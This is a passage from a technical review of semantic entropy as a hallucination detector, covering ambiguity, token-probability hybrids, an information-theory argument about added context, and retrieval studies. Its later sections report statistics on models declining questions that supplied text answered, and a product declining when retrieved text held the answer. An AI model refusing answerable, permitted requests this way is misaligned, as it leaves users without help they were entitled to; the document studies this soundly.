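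Training can make a model's answers more varied again. Li, Dai and Li (2026), in *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection*, started from the finding that Llama 3 8B gave ten identical answers for about 12% of its hallucinations on SQuAD. They fine-tuned three models on several paraphrases of each correct answer, and also used DPO to make the models prefer varied sets of paraphrases to repetitive ones. Neither method trained the models to give conflicting answers, but entropy rose more on questions they got wrong than on those they got right. With the threshold set so that 20% of right answers raised a false alarm, 33.7% of hallucinations on NQ-Open and 30.3% on SQuAD escaped detection before the extra training. Supervised fine-tuning on paraphrases cut these shares to 19.0% and 22.4%.

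The effect on accuracy varied. On TriviaQA, supervised fine-tuning on paraphrases raised Llama's AUROC from 0.778 to 0.807 but lowered its accuracy from 69.3% to 60.8%. DPO alone raised the AUROC to 0.816 and left accuracy at 69.5%. The DPO result shows that entropy can become better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones even when the number of errors hardly changes.

### Right answers that vary

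If a model is asked to name a continent and gives each of the seven equally often, its semantic entropy is $\ln 7$, or 1.95 nats, but it is never wrong. A model that splits evenly between the mutations G12C and G12D, when only one is the correct answer, is wrong half the time with an entropy of just $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats. Ranking the two questions by entropy would therefore wrongly mark the continent question as the more likely to produce an error.

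Other questions have several right answers because they are ambiguous. Pawar and colleagues cite an AmbigQA question about how many jurors sit in a criminal trial. The accepted answers include 6, 7, 12 and 15, because the number depends on the jurisdiction. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) takes another example from the same dataset: "What is it called when you mix up the letters of a word?" Both "dyslexia" and "anagram" are valid answers, depending on whether the question is about a learning disability or a word game.

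Incomplete reference answers make the effect of ambiguity hard to measure. If the reference for the jury question listed only 12, software would mark 15 as wrong, and high semantic entropy would count as detecting an error, although the model had made none. If the reference listed every valid answer, the same high entropy would count as a false alarm. In their fine-tuning study, Li and colleagues partly attribute their weaker detection results on NQ-Open to valid but differing answers.

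Semantic entropy can still be useful when questions are ambiguous. Pawar and colleagues accepted all the plausible answers on AmbigQA, and semantic entropy did as well there as on nearly any of their other benchmarks. This may be because AmbigQA had the lowest share of hallucinations whose sampled answers all fell into a single cluster, so the detector more often had variation to measure.

### Ambiguity or ignorance

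Researchers call uncertainty that comes from the question itself aleatoric, and uncertainty that comes from the model's lack of knowledge epistemic. Semantic entropy combines the two. If $Y$ is the meaning of the answer, $Z$ is the interpretation of the question and $x$ is the input, the entropy splits into two parts:

$$H(Y \mid x) = I(Y; Z \mid x) + H(Y \mid Z, x)$$

The first part, called mutual information, is the average drop in uncertainty from learning which interpretation applies. The second is the uncertainty left afterwards.

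Juries in criminal trials have 12 members in England and 15 in Scotland. Suppose a model gives the right number whenever a question names the country. When the question doesn't, the model answers for England half the time and for Scotland half the time. Its entropy is then 0.69 nats, all of it from the ambiguity of the question. Suppose a second model is asked about Scotland specifically and answers 12 half the time and 15 half the time. Its total entropy is also 0.69 nats, so the total can't be used to tell the two cases apart. But the second model's entropy comes entirely from uncertainty about the answer, and it is wrong half the time.

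One way to separate ambiguity from missing knowledge is to clarify the question and sample again. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) first attributes the uncertainty on each question to ambiguity, missing knowledge or both, then tests that attribution by clarifying the question. With Llama 3 8B and GPT-3.5, clarification reduced uncertainty by 28 to 67% on questions attributed to ambiguity. The reduction was smaller on questions attributed to both causes, and smallest on those attributed to missing knowledge.

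*From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) argues against using sampled answers to measure ambiguity. Two interpretations of a question may have the same answer, which hides the ambiguity, and a model that lacks knowledge may give varied answers even when the question is clear. The paper instead measures the spread over possible interpretations, which also avoids having to answer every version of the question.

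Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Volume*, also work from the question. They ask a language model for 20 expanded or reworded versions, turn each into an embedding of length 1, and place the embeddings side by side in a matrix $V$. After reducing the number of dimensions, they compute

$$\log \det (V^{\top} V + \epsilon I)$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents an infinite result when two versions are identical. The determinant is the squared volume of the shape that the embeddings span. For two embeddings with similarity $s$, it is $1 - s^2$, so similarities of 0.9 and 0.5 give 0.19 and 0.75. Versions that drift apart span a larger volume, which the method takes as a sign of ambiguity.

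On two datasets in which half the questions were ambiguous, semantic volume classified 58.0% and 55.7% of the questions correctly, where guessing would give 50%. Semantic entropy classified 50.2% and 51.4% correctly, but here it measured variation among the reworded questions, which is not its usual form. When the researchers used both measures to detect hallucinations in sampled answers from Llama 3.2 1B, semantic volume had an AUROC of 0.80 on TriviaQA, compared with 0.74 for semantic entropy. They excluded confident errors from their work, so the method does not address them.

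*The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* suggests using an estimate of ambiguity to adjust the uncertainty score before deciding which answers to reject. The adjustment depends on how accurate that estimate is, and at 56 to 58% accuracy, the estimate is often wrong.

### What the authors claimed

Farquhar and colleagues can reply that they set out to detect only confabulations. A model that names Dickens as the creator of Sergeant Cuff in every sample is wrong but not confabulating, so their method can miss this error without failing at its intended task.

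This is a fair defence of the method, but it means the broader claim that high semantic entropy goes with hallucination is only partly true, because consistent errors are hallucinations too. It also makes the narrower claim about confabulation close to true by definition. If a confabulation is an error that changes between samples, it will nearly always come with some entropy. Experiments are still needed to measure how many errors are confabulations and how often right answers also vary.

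In 2024, Farquhar and colleagues considered confabulation a major part of language models' errors, but Tan and colleagues' findings suggest that its share falls as models grow. A user who sees an entropy of zero cannot tell from the score whether the answer is right or is an error the method does not cover.

Restricting the claim to confabulations does not prevent false alarms either, since the jury question has high entropy without any error. A warning can still be useful if the system responds by asking which country the user means. A system that refuses to answer or reports a probable hallucination would treat an unclear question as a gap in the model's knowledge.

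### Adding token probabilities

When all the answers share a meaning, the token probabilities may still indicate uncertainty. On the TruthfulQA questions where Liu found a single cluster, semantic entropy was constant, so its AUROC was 0.50, while average token entropy had an AUROC of 0.60.

Ma and colleagues use logits, the raw scores that a model converts into token probabilities. The conversion keeps only the differences between scores. If two possible tokens have logits of 20 and 15, their probabilities are 99.3% and 0.7%, and logits of 10 and 5 give exactly the same result. Ma and colleagues argue that the discarded size carries information, because logits tend to be higher on material the model has learned well. For a cluster $C$ among $n$ sampled answers, their measure is

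$$U(C) = -\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i \in C} \frac{1}{T_i} \sum_{t=1}^{T_i} z_{i,t}$$

where $T_i$ is the number of tokens in answer $i$ and $z_{i,t}$ is the logit of its token $t$. Lower values mean more confidence. On questions with a single cluster, the AUROC was between 0.59 and 0.67. Over all questions, it was 3 to 6 points higher than that of semantic entropy, for example 0.81 against 0.75 for ERNIE on TriviaQA. The method requires access to logits, which companies that sell access to a model often don't provide.

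Pawar and colleagues tested several combinations that need only the sampled answers and their token probabilities. Their simplest score, TopK, measures how uncertain the model was about its tokens and how much its confidence differed between samples:

$$U_{\text{TopK}} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} H_i + \text{Var}(\bar{\ell}_i)$$

$H_i$ is the average entropy over the few most probable tokens at each step of answer $i$, and $\bar{\ell}_i$ is the average log-probability of the tokens in that answer.

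CoCoA, a method from *Uncertainty Quantification for LLMs through Minimum Bayes Risk* (2025), multiplies the uncertainty of one answer, $u(y)$, by its average difference from the samples:

$$U_{\text{CoCoA}} = u(y) \, (1 - \bar{s})$$

where $\bar{s}$ is the average similarity between that answer and the samples. Because of the multiplication, the score is still zero if every sample is identical to the answer. It escapes the single-cluster problem only when the wording, or some detail, differs enough to lower the similarity. In the paper's tests on Mistral 7B, multiplying did better than adding on six of seven tasks when $u$ came from the probability of the whole answer.

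The other two methods learn from answers labelled as hallucinated or not. Gated uses semantic entropy when there are at least two clusters and a classifier based on token features when there is only one. Stacked uses the same classifier for every question, with both semantic and token features as input. The table gives AUROCs for GPT-5.4, using the whole-answer version of CoCoA and the version of Stacked that includes von Neumann entropy and related measures of similarity between answers.

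| Benchmark | TopK | CoCoA | Stacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA Omni Finance | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| AmbigQA | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| HotpotQA | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| SQuAD | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| Financial Summaries | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| Long-Text QA | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.63 |
| Cheque Generation | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.81 |

All three beat standard semantic entropy on every benchmark. TopK did so using only differences in confidence between samples. The other half of its formula contributed nothing because GPT-5.4's interface returned only one candidate token per step, which makes $H_i$ zero.

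Across the 26 combinations of model and benchmark that allowed a comparison, a version of Stacked came first or tied for first in 11, CoCoA in seven, TopK in five, Gated in three and a purely semantic score in one. Stacked's AUROC was within 0.05 of the best in 20 of the 26. However, Stacked had the advantage of training on labelled examples from each benchmark, and some of what it learned may not transfer. On SQuAD, for example, answer length was one of its strongest predictors, probably because the correct answers are short. On every benchmark, the leading method's confidence interval overlapped that of at least one other method.

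Token probabilities only partly solve this problem. Among questions with a single cluster, the median TopK score was higher for hallucinations than for other answers on six of seven benchmarks. But depending on the benchmark, between 21 and 56% of those hallucinations scored below the median for non-hallucinated answers, compared with the 50% expected from a useless score. Raising the sampling temperature doesn't reliably help either. As it increased from 0.5 to 1.2, the average AUROC of the Stacked versions rose from 0.63 to 0.71 on HotpotQA but fell from 0.70 to 0.46 on AmbigQA.

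When a model is confident in both the meaning and the tokens of a false answer, a second model may still help detect the error. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same mistake on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B made a self-consistent error. They passed one model's answer to a second model, trained a probe on the second model's hidden states, and combined its score with the score from a probe on the first model's hidden states. For self-consistent errors by Qwen2.5 7B on SciQ, the AUROC rose from 0.83 to 0.88 with Llama 3.1 70B as the second model. With Qwen2.5 72B, it rose to 0.87, but the best weighting ignored the first model's hidden states, so the score no longer measured the first model's uncertainty. That gain may have come simply from the second model's greater knowledge.

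## The argument that added context lowers entropy

A detector leaves a model's errors in place and tries to flag them. The claim about tagged context is more ambitious, because it implies that changing the input can prevent some of those errors. Farquhar and colleagues point in a similar direction when they suggest that a system could respond to likely confabulations by giving the model material from a search. The reasoning has three premises:

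1. Hallucination rises with semantic entropy, given the input.
2. Adding context lowers that entropy.
3. Tags let a model use the context better than it would use the same text without them.

If all three hold, tagged context should reduce hallucination.

### What would refute each premise

Premise 1 describes a tendency across many questions, so one consistent error does not refute it. It would be false for a model if the error rate stayed level or fell as entropy rose, measured on a representative set of questions with reliable labels. Published AUROCs range from no better than chance to well above it, depending on the model, the task and the clustering method, so the premise has to be checked for each use.

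Testing premise 2 requires measuring entropy on the same questions with and without the context, using the same model, temperature and clustering method. If the average entropy is no lower with the context, the premise is false for that setting. A rise in entropy on a single question refutes only the stronger claim that context always lowers entropy.

Premise 3 is false if a model makes just as many errors on tagged passages as on the same passages without tags. Comparing tagged context with no context cannot test the premise, because that adds the context and the tags at the same time.

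Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion does not strictly follow. Premise 1 compares different questions, while the conclusion is about changing the input for a single question. Lowering the sampling temperature, for example, reduces entropy without changing the model's most probable answer. The argument therefore needs a stronger version of premise 1, in which adding context does not change the relationship between entropy and error.

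Xiao and Wang tried to lower uncertainty directly by penalising words chosen under high uncertainty when their captioning and table-description models searched for a sentence. This reduced hallucination but also somewhat lowered a standard quality score. The trade-off was better when they penalised only epistemic uncertainty, which they measured by how much several separately trained copies of a model disagreed. So lowering uncertainty can reduce errors, but the effect depends on which type falls, and semantic entropy does not separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty.

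### The conditioning theorem

Premise 2 resembles a theorem of information theory, often shortened to "conditioning reduces entropy". Let $X$ be the question, $C$ the context and $Y$ the meaning of the answer. Then

$$H(Y \mid X, C) \le H(Y \mid X)$$

*Some Useful Information Inequalities*, a set of lecture slides, gives the theorem the more careful name "conditioning does not increase entropy". Adding context leaves the entropy unchanged only if the context and the answer are independent given the question.

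Both sides are averages. For one question $x$, the theorem becomes

$$\sum_c P(c \mid x)\, H(Y \mid x, c) \le H(Y \mid x)$$

where $P(c \mid x)$ is the probability that the context is $c$. Semantic entropy with a particular passage is a single term of this sum, $H(Y \mid x, c)$. The theorem limits the average of these terms but not any one of them.

The gap between the two sides is the mutual information between context and answer:

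$$H(Y \mid x) - \sum_c P(c \mid x)\, H(Y \mid x, c) = \sum_c P(c \mid x) \sum_y P(y \mid x, c) \ln \frac{P(y \mid x, c)}{P(y \mid x)}$$

The inner sum on the right is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far a context moves the distribution of answers. Scarlett (2022), in *CS3236 Lecture Notes #1*, uses the fact that $\ln a$ is at most $a - 1$ to prove that this divergence is never negative. Its average is therefore never negative either, so added context cannot raise entropy on average.

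### A context that raises entropy

Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B, and a retrieval system returns one of two passages. It returns the decisive passage, which makes A certain, with probability 0.8, and otherwise returns the disputed passage, which makes A and B equally likely. Without a passage, the probability of A is $0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.9$.

| Input | Probability of A | Probability of B | Entropy (nats) |
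|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.325 |
| Question and decisive passage | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Question and disputed passage | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.693 |

The average entropy with a passage is $0.8 \times 0 + 0.2 \times 0.693 = 0.139$ nats, below the starting value of 0.325, as the theorem requires. But the disputed passage raises the entropy to 0.693, more than twice the starting value.

The increase in entropy is appropriate because the disputed passage shows that the earlier confidence in A was too high for this case. The disputed passage is also more informative than the decisive one, since it shifts the distribution of answers by 0.511 nats of divergence, compared with 0.105.

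Contexts that raise entropy can be more common than contexts that lower it. In one of Scarlett's examples, a variable has an entropy of 0.611 nats, and learning the value of a second variable reduces this to 0.607 on average. But one of the second variable's two values, which occurs 60% of the time, raises the entropy to 0.637.

### Why the theorem may not bind a language model

The theorem applies to quantities that share one joint distribution, which assigns a probability to every combination of question, context and answer. This is why the probability of A without a passage had to be 0.9, the weighted average of its probabilities with a passage. A language model's probabilities need not average this way, because a prompt without a passage is a separate input with its own distribution of answers.

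Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Australia and answers "Canberra" 98% of the time and "Sydney" 2%, which gives an entropy of 0.098 nats. The retrieval system then supplies travel articles about Sydney, and after reading any one of them the model splits evenly between the two cities. The entropy is now 0.693 nats for every article, so it has risen on average. This could not happen if all the answers came from one joint distribution, because the probabilities without an article would then be the average of the probabilities with each article, which is an even split.

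The theorem does apply if an experimenter chooses passages at random and pools the answers. The entropy of the pool will then be at least as high as the entropy for a single passage, averaged over the passages. But the pool contains no answers given without a passage, which are the ones premise 2 is about.

Next-token models might seem to escape this problem because their probabilities always fit one joint distribution over token strings, whatever their training. *Inconsistencies in Masked Language Models* (Young, Chen and You, 2023) points out that this holds because the probabilities supply exactly as many free numbers as the joint distribution needs. Masked language models, which fill gaps using the text on both sides, supply too many. For strings of two words from a vocabulary of two, the joint distribution has three free numbers, but predicting each word from the other gives four.

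Extra probabilities can contradict each other. *CONTESTS* (2024) illustrates this with a two-word sentence in which each word is "yes" or "no". Suppose a model gives the second word a 0.9 probability of being "yes", and the first word a 0.9 probability of being "yes" when the second is. The probability that both are "yes" is then 0.81. But if the model also gives the first word only a 0.1 probability of being "yes", and the second word a 0.1 probability of being "yes" when the first is, the probability that both are "yes" is 0.01. In tests, Young and colleagues found that two ways of masking the same multiple-choice question led UL2-20B, a 20-billion-parameter model, to different answers 14% of the time on average.

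A next-token model avoids contradictions of this kind, but its joint distribution is over strings of tokens, not facts. "Question, answer" and "question, passage, answer" are different strings. Averaging over all possible passages gives the probability that the answer appears after some passage, not the probability that it comes straight after the question, which is what a prompt without context gives.

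The average also depends on how often each passage appears, and a retrieval system chooses passages by its own rules rather than with the probabilities used in the theorem. In the two-passage example, if the system returned the disputed passage more than 47% of the time, the average entropy with a passage would exceed the 0.325 nats for the question alone.

### How consistent models are in practice

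*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) tested whether models gave consistent probabilities for linked events. For example, models forecast whether a party would win the US presidency, whether it would win the popular vote, and how likely each was given the other. These forecasts can be multiplied in two ways to get the probability that both events happen, and the results should match. At temperature 0, GPT-4 had "strong" violations in 58.8% of cases. The threshold for "strong" was fairly low, equivalent to a gap of 4 percentage points between the two results.

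More recent models do better. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) tested seven models on the law of total probability, the rule that the travel-article example breaks. In some items, a model read reports on a claim and each source's track record. In separate calls, it gave the probability that the claim was true, the probability that a source was careful, and the probability of the claim if the source was careful or careless. Suppose a model says a source is 70% likely to be careful, and the claim is 90% likely to be true if the source is careful and 50% if it is careless. These answers imply a 78% probability for the claim, so a direct answer of 70% would be inconsistent.

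GPT-6.1 Sol's direct answers differed from the implied ones by 1.5 percentage points on average, and Claude Opus 5.5's by 1.9. Potash also asked some questions in three wordings, to separate random variation from lasting inconsistency. Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro had substantial inconsistencies that persisted across the wordings. All seven models were close to consistent on items with artificial data that stated every number needed for the calculation. Claims with several linked parts, adapted from an existing dataset, were harder. Haiku's direct answers to these tended to exceed the implied ones even when the item stated every number, and the largest gaps came when the item described the evidence in words such as "usually".

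If sampled answers showed gaps of this size, the best models would roughly follow the theorem. In the two-passage example, a model that was 2 points off might give A a probability of 0.92 without a passage. Its entropy would be 0.279 nats, still twice the average with a passage. However, Potash tested stated probabilities, and the records stayed in the prompt throughout. Adding a passage changes the prompt much more, so a model that passes this test could still violate the theorem when given one.

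### Lower entropy without more truth

Even if premise 2 holds and a passage lowers the entropy, the drop does not show whether the answers have improved. The table gives invented cases with one right answer, one wrong answer and the option of abstaining.

| Effect of the added text | Right answers | Wrong answers | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| An accurate passage persuades the model | 60% → 98% | 40% → 2% | 0.673 → 0.098 |
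| A misleading passage persuades the model | 60% → 2% | 40% → 98% | 0.673 → 0.098 |
| A passage corrects a consistent error | 0% → 100% | 100% → 0% | 0 → 0 |
| A passage casts doubt on a consistent error | 0% → 50% | 100% → 50% | 0 → 0.693 |
| The model abstains half the time | 60% → 30% | 40% → 20% | 0.673 → 1.030 |
| The model always abstains | 60% → 0% | 40% → 0% | 0.673 → 0 |

The accurate and misleading passages have exactly the same effect on entropy, because the formula uses only the probabilities of the answers, not which answer is right. A calibrated model with an entropy of 0.098 nats would be wrong at most 9% of the time. With the misleading passage, the model is wrong 98% of the time, so it is not calibrated on that input, even if it was calibrated without the passage. This is a realistic danger, since *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?* (Zhou, Medina and Chawla, 2026) found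 that misleading context often led models to give confident wrong answers.

The misleading passage raises the hallucination rate from 40% to 98% when answers are judged against the facts. A test that checks only whether the passage supports the answers would record a success, because it would find a rate of only 2%.

Context can also reduce errors without reducing entropy. Suppose a model always answers "Sydney" when asked for the capital of Australia. If adding a passage makes it always answer "Canberra", the entropy is zero before and after. If the passage makes it answer "Canberra" only half the time, errors fall by half but entropy rises. Consistent errors appear to make up a larger share of the mistakes of larger models, so as models get larger, semantic entropy may fail to detect a growing share of the errors that context can fix.

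Entropy sometimes falls even when there were no errors to remove. Park and Cho (2025), in *Efficient semantic uncertainty quantification in language models via diversity-steered sampling*, discuss a prompt that asks for a way to measure the Hubble constant, the rate at which the universe expands. This question has several correct answers. Adding "using quasars" narrows the choice and should lower the entropy, although the earlier answers were also correct.

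### Abstention

Models given a passage are often instructed to answer only from it and to decline if the answer is not there. If the passage is irrelevant, a model that follows this instruction will decline every time, and the entropy will be zero if the software puts all the abstentions in one cluster. The model then makes no false statements, but it also gives no correct answers. In the table's last row, declining avoids 40 wrong answers in every 100 but loses 60 right ones, which is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does more than one and a half times as much harm as a missed right one.

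Occasional abstention, by contrast, raises entropy. Park and Cho count an admission of ignorance as a separate meaning that signals a gap in the model's knowledge. If a model that is wrong 40% of the time starts abstaining half the time, the abstentions form an additional cluster, so entropy rises from 0.673 to 1.030 nats even though wrong answers fall to 20%. A study of added context needs to report right answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately, because entropy can rise or fall as a model becomes more cautious.

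### What a tag could add

A tag can supply information that the passage lacks, such as its origin, date or reliability. It can also make information already in the passage easier for the model to use. To separate these effects, imagine a perfect reader who draws every correct inference from the text. Let $T$ be the true answer and $G$ the tag. The new information that the tag gives this reader, on average, is

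$$I(T; G \mid x, C) = H(T \mid x, C) - H(T \mid x, C, G)$$

Suppose one passage dates a product launch to 1998 and another to 1999. If the reader has no reason to prefer either, the uncertainty is 0.693 nats. Tags then show that the first passage is the company's press release and the second an anonymous forum post. If the reader now gives 1998 a probability of 0.9, the uncertainty falls to 0.325 nats. Current models can reason about reliability in this way, at least when the prompt states every probability. Given such prompts, all seven models in Potash's study gave almost exact answers to the items with artificial data, including items about sources with different track records. If a tag gives only a publisher's name, the model also has to know how reliable that publisher is.

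If software can work out the tag from the passage alone, the tag adds no new information. This follows from the data processing inequality (included in both Scarlett's notes and *Some Useful Information Inequalities*), which implies that processing an observation cannot reduce uncertainty on average. A label such as "Passage" therefore gives the perfect reader no new information about the answer. A reliability rating from another model might add some if that model draws on knowledge from outside the passage.

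The tag "(source 3626)" could belong to either group. The number is uninformative if a database assigned it arbitrarily, but the tag's position may be informative. Suppose two biographies run together and the text continues, "She died in 1962." A tag between the biographies can show which woman the sentence describes. If the text already makes this clear, the perfect reader learns nothing from the tag.

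A tag that adds no new information can still help a real model, because real models read imperfectly. A model may overlook a relevant sentence in a long input or attach a fact from one passage to a person in another, and clear markers could make both mistakes less likely. At best, though, such tags would let the model do as well as a perfect reader does with the untagged text.

An experiment could separate the two effects by comparing passages without tags, passages with arbitrary markers, and passages with tags that give their origin. If the passage boundaries were already clear, an improvement from arbitrary markers would suggest that the markers made the passages easier to use. A further improvement from the origin tags would suggest that the information about origin helped. A fourth version could give the origin in an ordinary sentence, to test whether the tag format matters.

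Measuring only entropy in such an experiment could make a useful tag look harmful. For example, the misleading passage reduced right answers to 2%. If a tag identifies it as parody and the model then disregards it, right answers return to 60%. The error rate falls from 98% to 40%, but entropy rises from 0.098 to 0.673 nats.

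## What added context does to entropy and error

To check their entropy probes, Kossen and colleagues tested Llama 2 7B on the same TriviaQA questions with and without the accompanying text, from which a reader can easily get the answer. Adding the text raised accuracy from 26% to 78% and lowered mean semantic entropy from 1.84 to 0.50. If the entropies are in nats, the model went from the equivalent of about six equally probable answers per question to fewer than two.

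This is strong evidence that a helpful passage lowers both entropy and error. The researchers computed semantic entropy from sampled answers in both conditions, and the change is too large to be explained by sampling noise. Estimates from ten samples are furthest below the true entropy when it is high, so the true drop was probably larger. Both error rates are also within the limits for a calibrated model, which are 84% at 1.84 nats and 39% at 0.50 nats.

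However, the passages nearly give the model the answer, so it only has to find a fact in a text instead of remembering it. Like Farquhar and colleagues, Kossen and colleagues normally leave the passages out because including them makes the questions too easy. The averages also don't show whether the model gave varied answers or the same answer every time to the 22% of questions it still got wrong.

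The experiment provides no evidence about tags. It compared a passage with no passage, and never the same passage with and without a tag.

### Irrelevant passages

Systems that answer questions from documents usually have to search for the documents first, an approach called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The search often returns text that doesn't help. In *Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG*, Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi (2025) tested several kinds of added text on Llama 2 7B Chat and Mistral 7B. They used 3,000 questions from each of three datasets and sampled ten answers to each question at temperature 1. The table gives averages for PopQA, a set of short factual questions. "Distinct meanings" is calculated from the similarity between answers and equals the number of clusters when the answers form strict groups.

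| Added text | Semantic entropy, Llama 2 | Semantic entropy, Mistral | Distinct meanings, Llama 2 | Distinct meanings, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.86 | 5.66 | 4.25 | 4.18 |
| Irrelevant document | 4.37 | 3.73 | 2.28 | 1.08 |
| Results of a keyword search | 3.45 | 3.68 | 1.42 | 1.16 |
| Relevant document | 3.19 | 3.26 | 1.17 | 1.08 |

These entropies are on a different scale from those of Kossen and colleagues because Soudani and colleagues used the 2023 formula, under which even a single cluster has a high entropy if its sampled wordings are improbable. The last two columns therefore help confirm that the meanings changed and not only the wording.

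Irrelevant documents lowered the entropy without making the models more accurate. For Mistral, an irrelevant document reduced the number of distinct meanings as much as a relevant one did. Repeated abstentions might explain some of this, because they all share one meaning. The researchers scored answers by exact match with a reference, which counts an abstention as wrong, so the accuracy figures can't show how often the models abstained.

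On questions that Llama 2 answered identically with and without the irrelevant document, semantic entropy rose on all three datasets, from 3.90 to 4.32 on PopQA. The average over all PopQA questions fell, so the drop must have come from questions where the document changed the answer.

### When the passage changes the answer

Soudani and colleagues also sorted questions by whether the model was right before and after it received a passage. They argue that uncertainty should fall when a true passage supports the model's answer and rise when the passage contradicts it. These are the results for Llama 2 on PopQA, with passages from a neural search system called Contriever:

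| Answer without the passage | Answer with the passage | Entropy without | Entropy with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 3.79 | 3.16 |
| Wrong | Right | 5.09 | 3.01 |
| Wrong | Same wrong answer | 4.10 | 3.38 |
| Right | Wrong | 4.19 | 3.41 |

Average entropy fell in all four cases, including the one where the passage turned a right answer into a wrong one, so a drop in entropy is poor evidence that a passage helped. The size of the drop is more informative, since it was 2.08 where the passage corrected an error and 0.78 where it introduced one.

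Among answers given with a passage, the wrong ones still had higher entropy than the right ones, so entropy remained somewhat useful for detecting errors. But the wrong answers given with a passage had lower entropy than the right answers given without one. A warning threshold chosen on questions without passages would therefore miss many errors once a system started adding passages.

Results vary a good deal around the averages. Semantic entropy should rise when a passage turns a right answer into a wrong one. It did so on 29% of such questions in PopQA, 36% in NQ-Open and 55% in TriviaQA.

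### False passages

Misleading passages are common in search results. In *LODESTAR*, Hsu, Ko and colleagues (2026) collected the top ten passages for each of 5,008 questions from five datasets and had two language models judge which were misleading. The share was between 20% and 35%, depending on the search system. More powerful systems returned more misleading passages, probably because a passage has to be close to the subject of the question to mislead.

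The researchers then had Llama 3.1 8B answer each question ten times, reading a different passage each time. They measured the entropy of its first answer token, not semantic entropy. This entropy averaged 1.22 nats for misleading passages and 1.33 for the rest, so the model was, on average, no less certain when it read something false. The comparison does not prove that false passages produce more confidence than accurate ones, because the rest included passages that were merely unhelpful.

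Hsu and colleagues found that choosing whichever of the ten answers had the lowest entropy improved the answers overall. Their overlap with the reference answers, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.515, compared with 0.477 for answers based on the top search result. But this method did not help the system avoid misleading passages. The chosen answer came from a misleading passage 30.3% of the time, and a random choice would have done so 28.9% of the time.

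To fix this, they used reinforcement learning to find a short instruction that, placed between the passage and the question, raised the entropy on misleading passages relative to accurate ones. In one example, the entropy was 0.0013 nats with the misleading passage and 0.0021 with the accurate one, so the system chose the wrong answer. With the instruction, the figures became 0.0121 and 0.0039, and it chose the right one. Across all questions, the share of answers based on misleading passages fell from 30.3% to 26.0%, and the overlap score rose to 0.534.

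The instruction was the same for every passage, so it didn't indicate which ones were false, but it still changed how the model responded to them. In the example, the added text led to a better answer but raised the entropy of both candidates, whereas tagged context is claimed to lower it.

Search results can also mix true and false text. *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (2026) reports that the accuracy of GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 fell steadily as the share of misleading text grew. The models also expressed their wrong answers more confidently, noticeably so even when only part of the text was misleading. Expressed confidence differs from low entropy, but it would make an error just as hard for a reader to spot.

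### Incomplete passages and abstention

A passage can be accurate and on topic but still not answer the question. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) call a context sufficient if someone could construct a plausible answer to the question from the information in it. "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient for the question "What country does Ali live in?", because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille makes it sufficient. The definition does not require the context to be true, so a passage that clearly states a false answer can also be sufficient.

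Labelling each context as sufficient or insufficient lets researchers separate errors in finding information from errors in reading it. Gemini 1.5 Pro, which labelled the contexts, agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 difficult test cases. On Musique, a set of questions that require combining several facts, 55% of the contexts were insufficient.

Adding retrieved text made all three of the larger models abstain less:

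| Model | Abstentions without retrieval | Abstentions with retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.1% | 52% |
| GPT-4o | 34.4% | 31.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 18.6% |

Without retrieval, Gemini 1.5 Pro abstained on every question, so it gave no wrong answers. With retrieval, it attempted 81% of them, but its number of wrong answers could not fall, however many right answers it gained. If the software grouped all the abstentions together, semantic entropy was also zero without retrieval and could not fall either.

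The models also made errors when the context was sufficient, usually giving a wrong answer more often than they abstained. Better search alone would not have removed these errors. When the context was insufficient, the leading models were still right 35 to 62% of the time. Some of those correct answers came from memory, some were lucky guesses on yes-or-no questions, and some combined a fragment of the passage with something the model already knew. A system that declined whenever the context was insufficient would lose all of these correct answers.

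Joren and colleagues had more success when they combined the sufficiency label with the model's estimate of its own confidence and declined the questions with the worst combined scores. This raised the share of right answers among the questions attempted by 2 to 10%, depending on the model. Training models to say "I don't know" was less reliable. The retrained models often gave a higher share of right answers, but they still gave wrong answers more often than they abstained.

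Later models still differ widely in how readily they abstain. *LIT-RAGBench* (2026) measured how often models declined questions that the supplied text answered. Averaged over Japanese and English, the rate was 26% for Claude Sonnet 4, 6.5% for GPT-5 and 4.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude's tendency to abstain helped when sources conflicted. It identified the contradiction and abstained in every such task, while many other models relied on one source without checking it against the others. The tendency can also vary with language, as Claude declined 37% of answerable questions in English and 15% in Japanese.

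An overall score can hide this kind of failure. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) traced each failure to the text the system had retrieved. In pilot runs of one commercial product, in a third of the failures, the system declined to answer even though the retrieved text contained the answer. More context would not help in those cases. Fixing them would require changing when the system declines, which might also let through more wrong answers.

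### Web search

*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) measured hallucination with and without web search on tasks closer to professional work. The benchmark starts from 950 questions about legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and programming, and each question leads to a conversation with several follow-ups. Outside programming, the models had to cite a source for their factual claims, and an automated judge looked up and read the sources. A claim counted as a hallucination if its source did not exist or did not support it.

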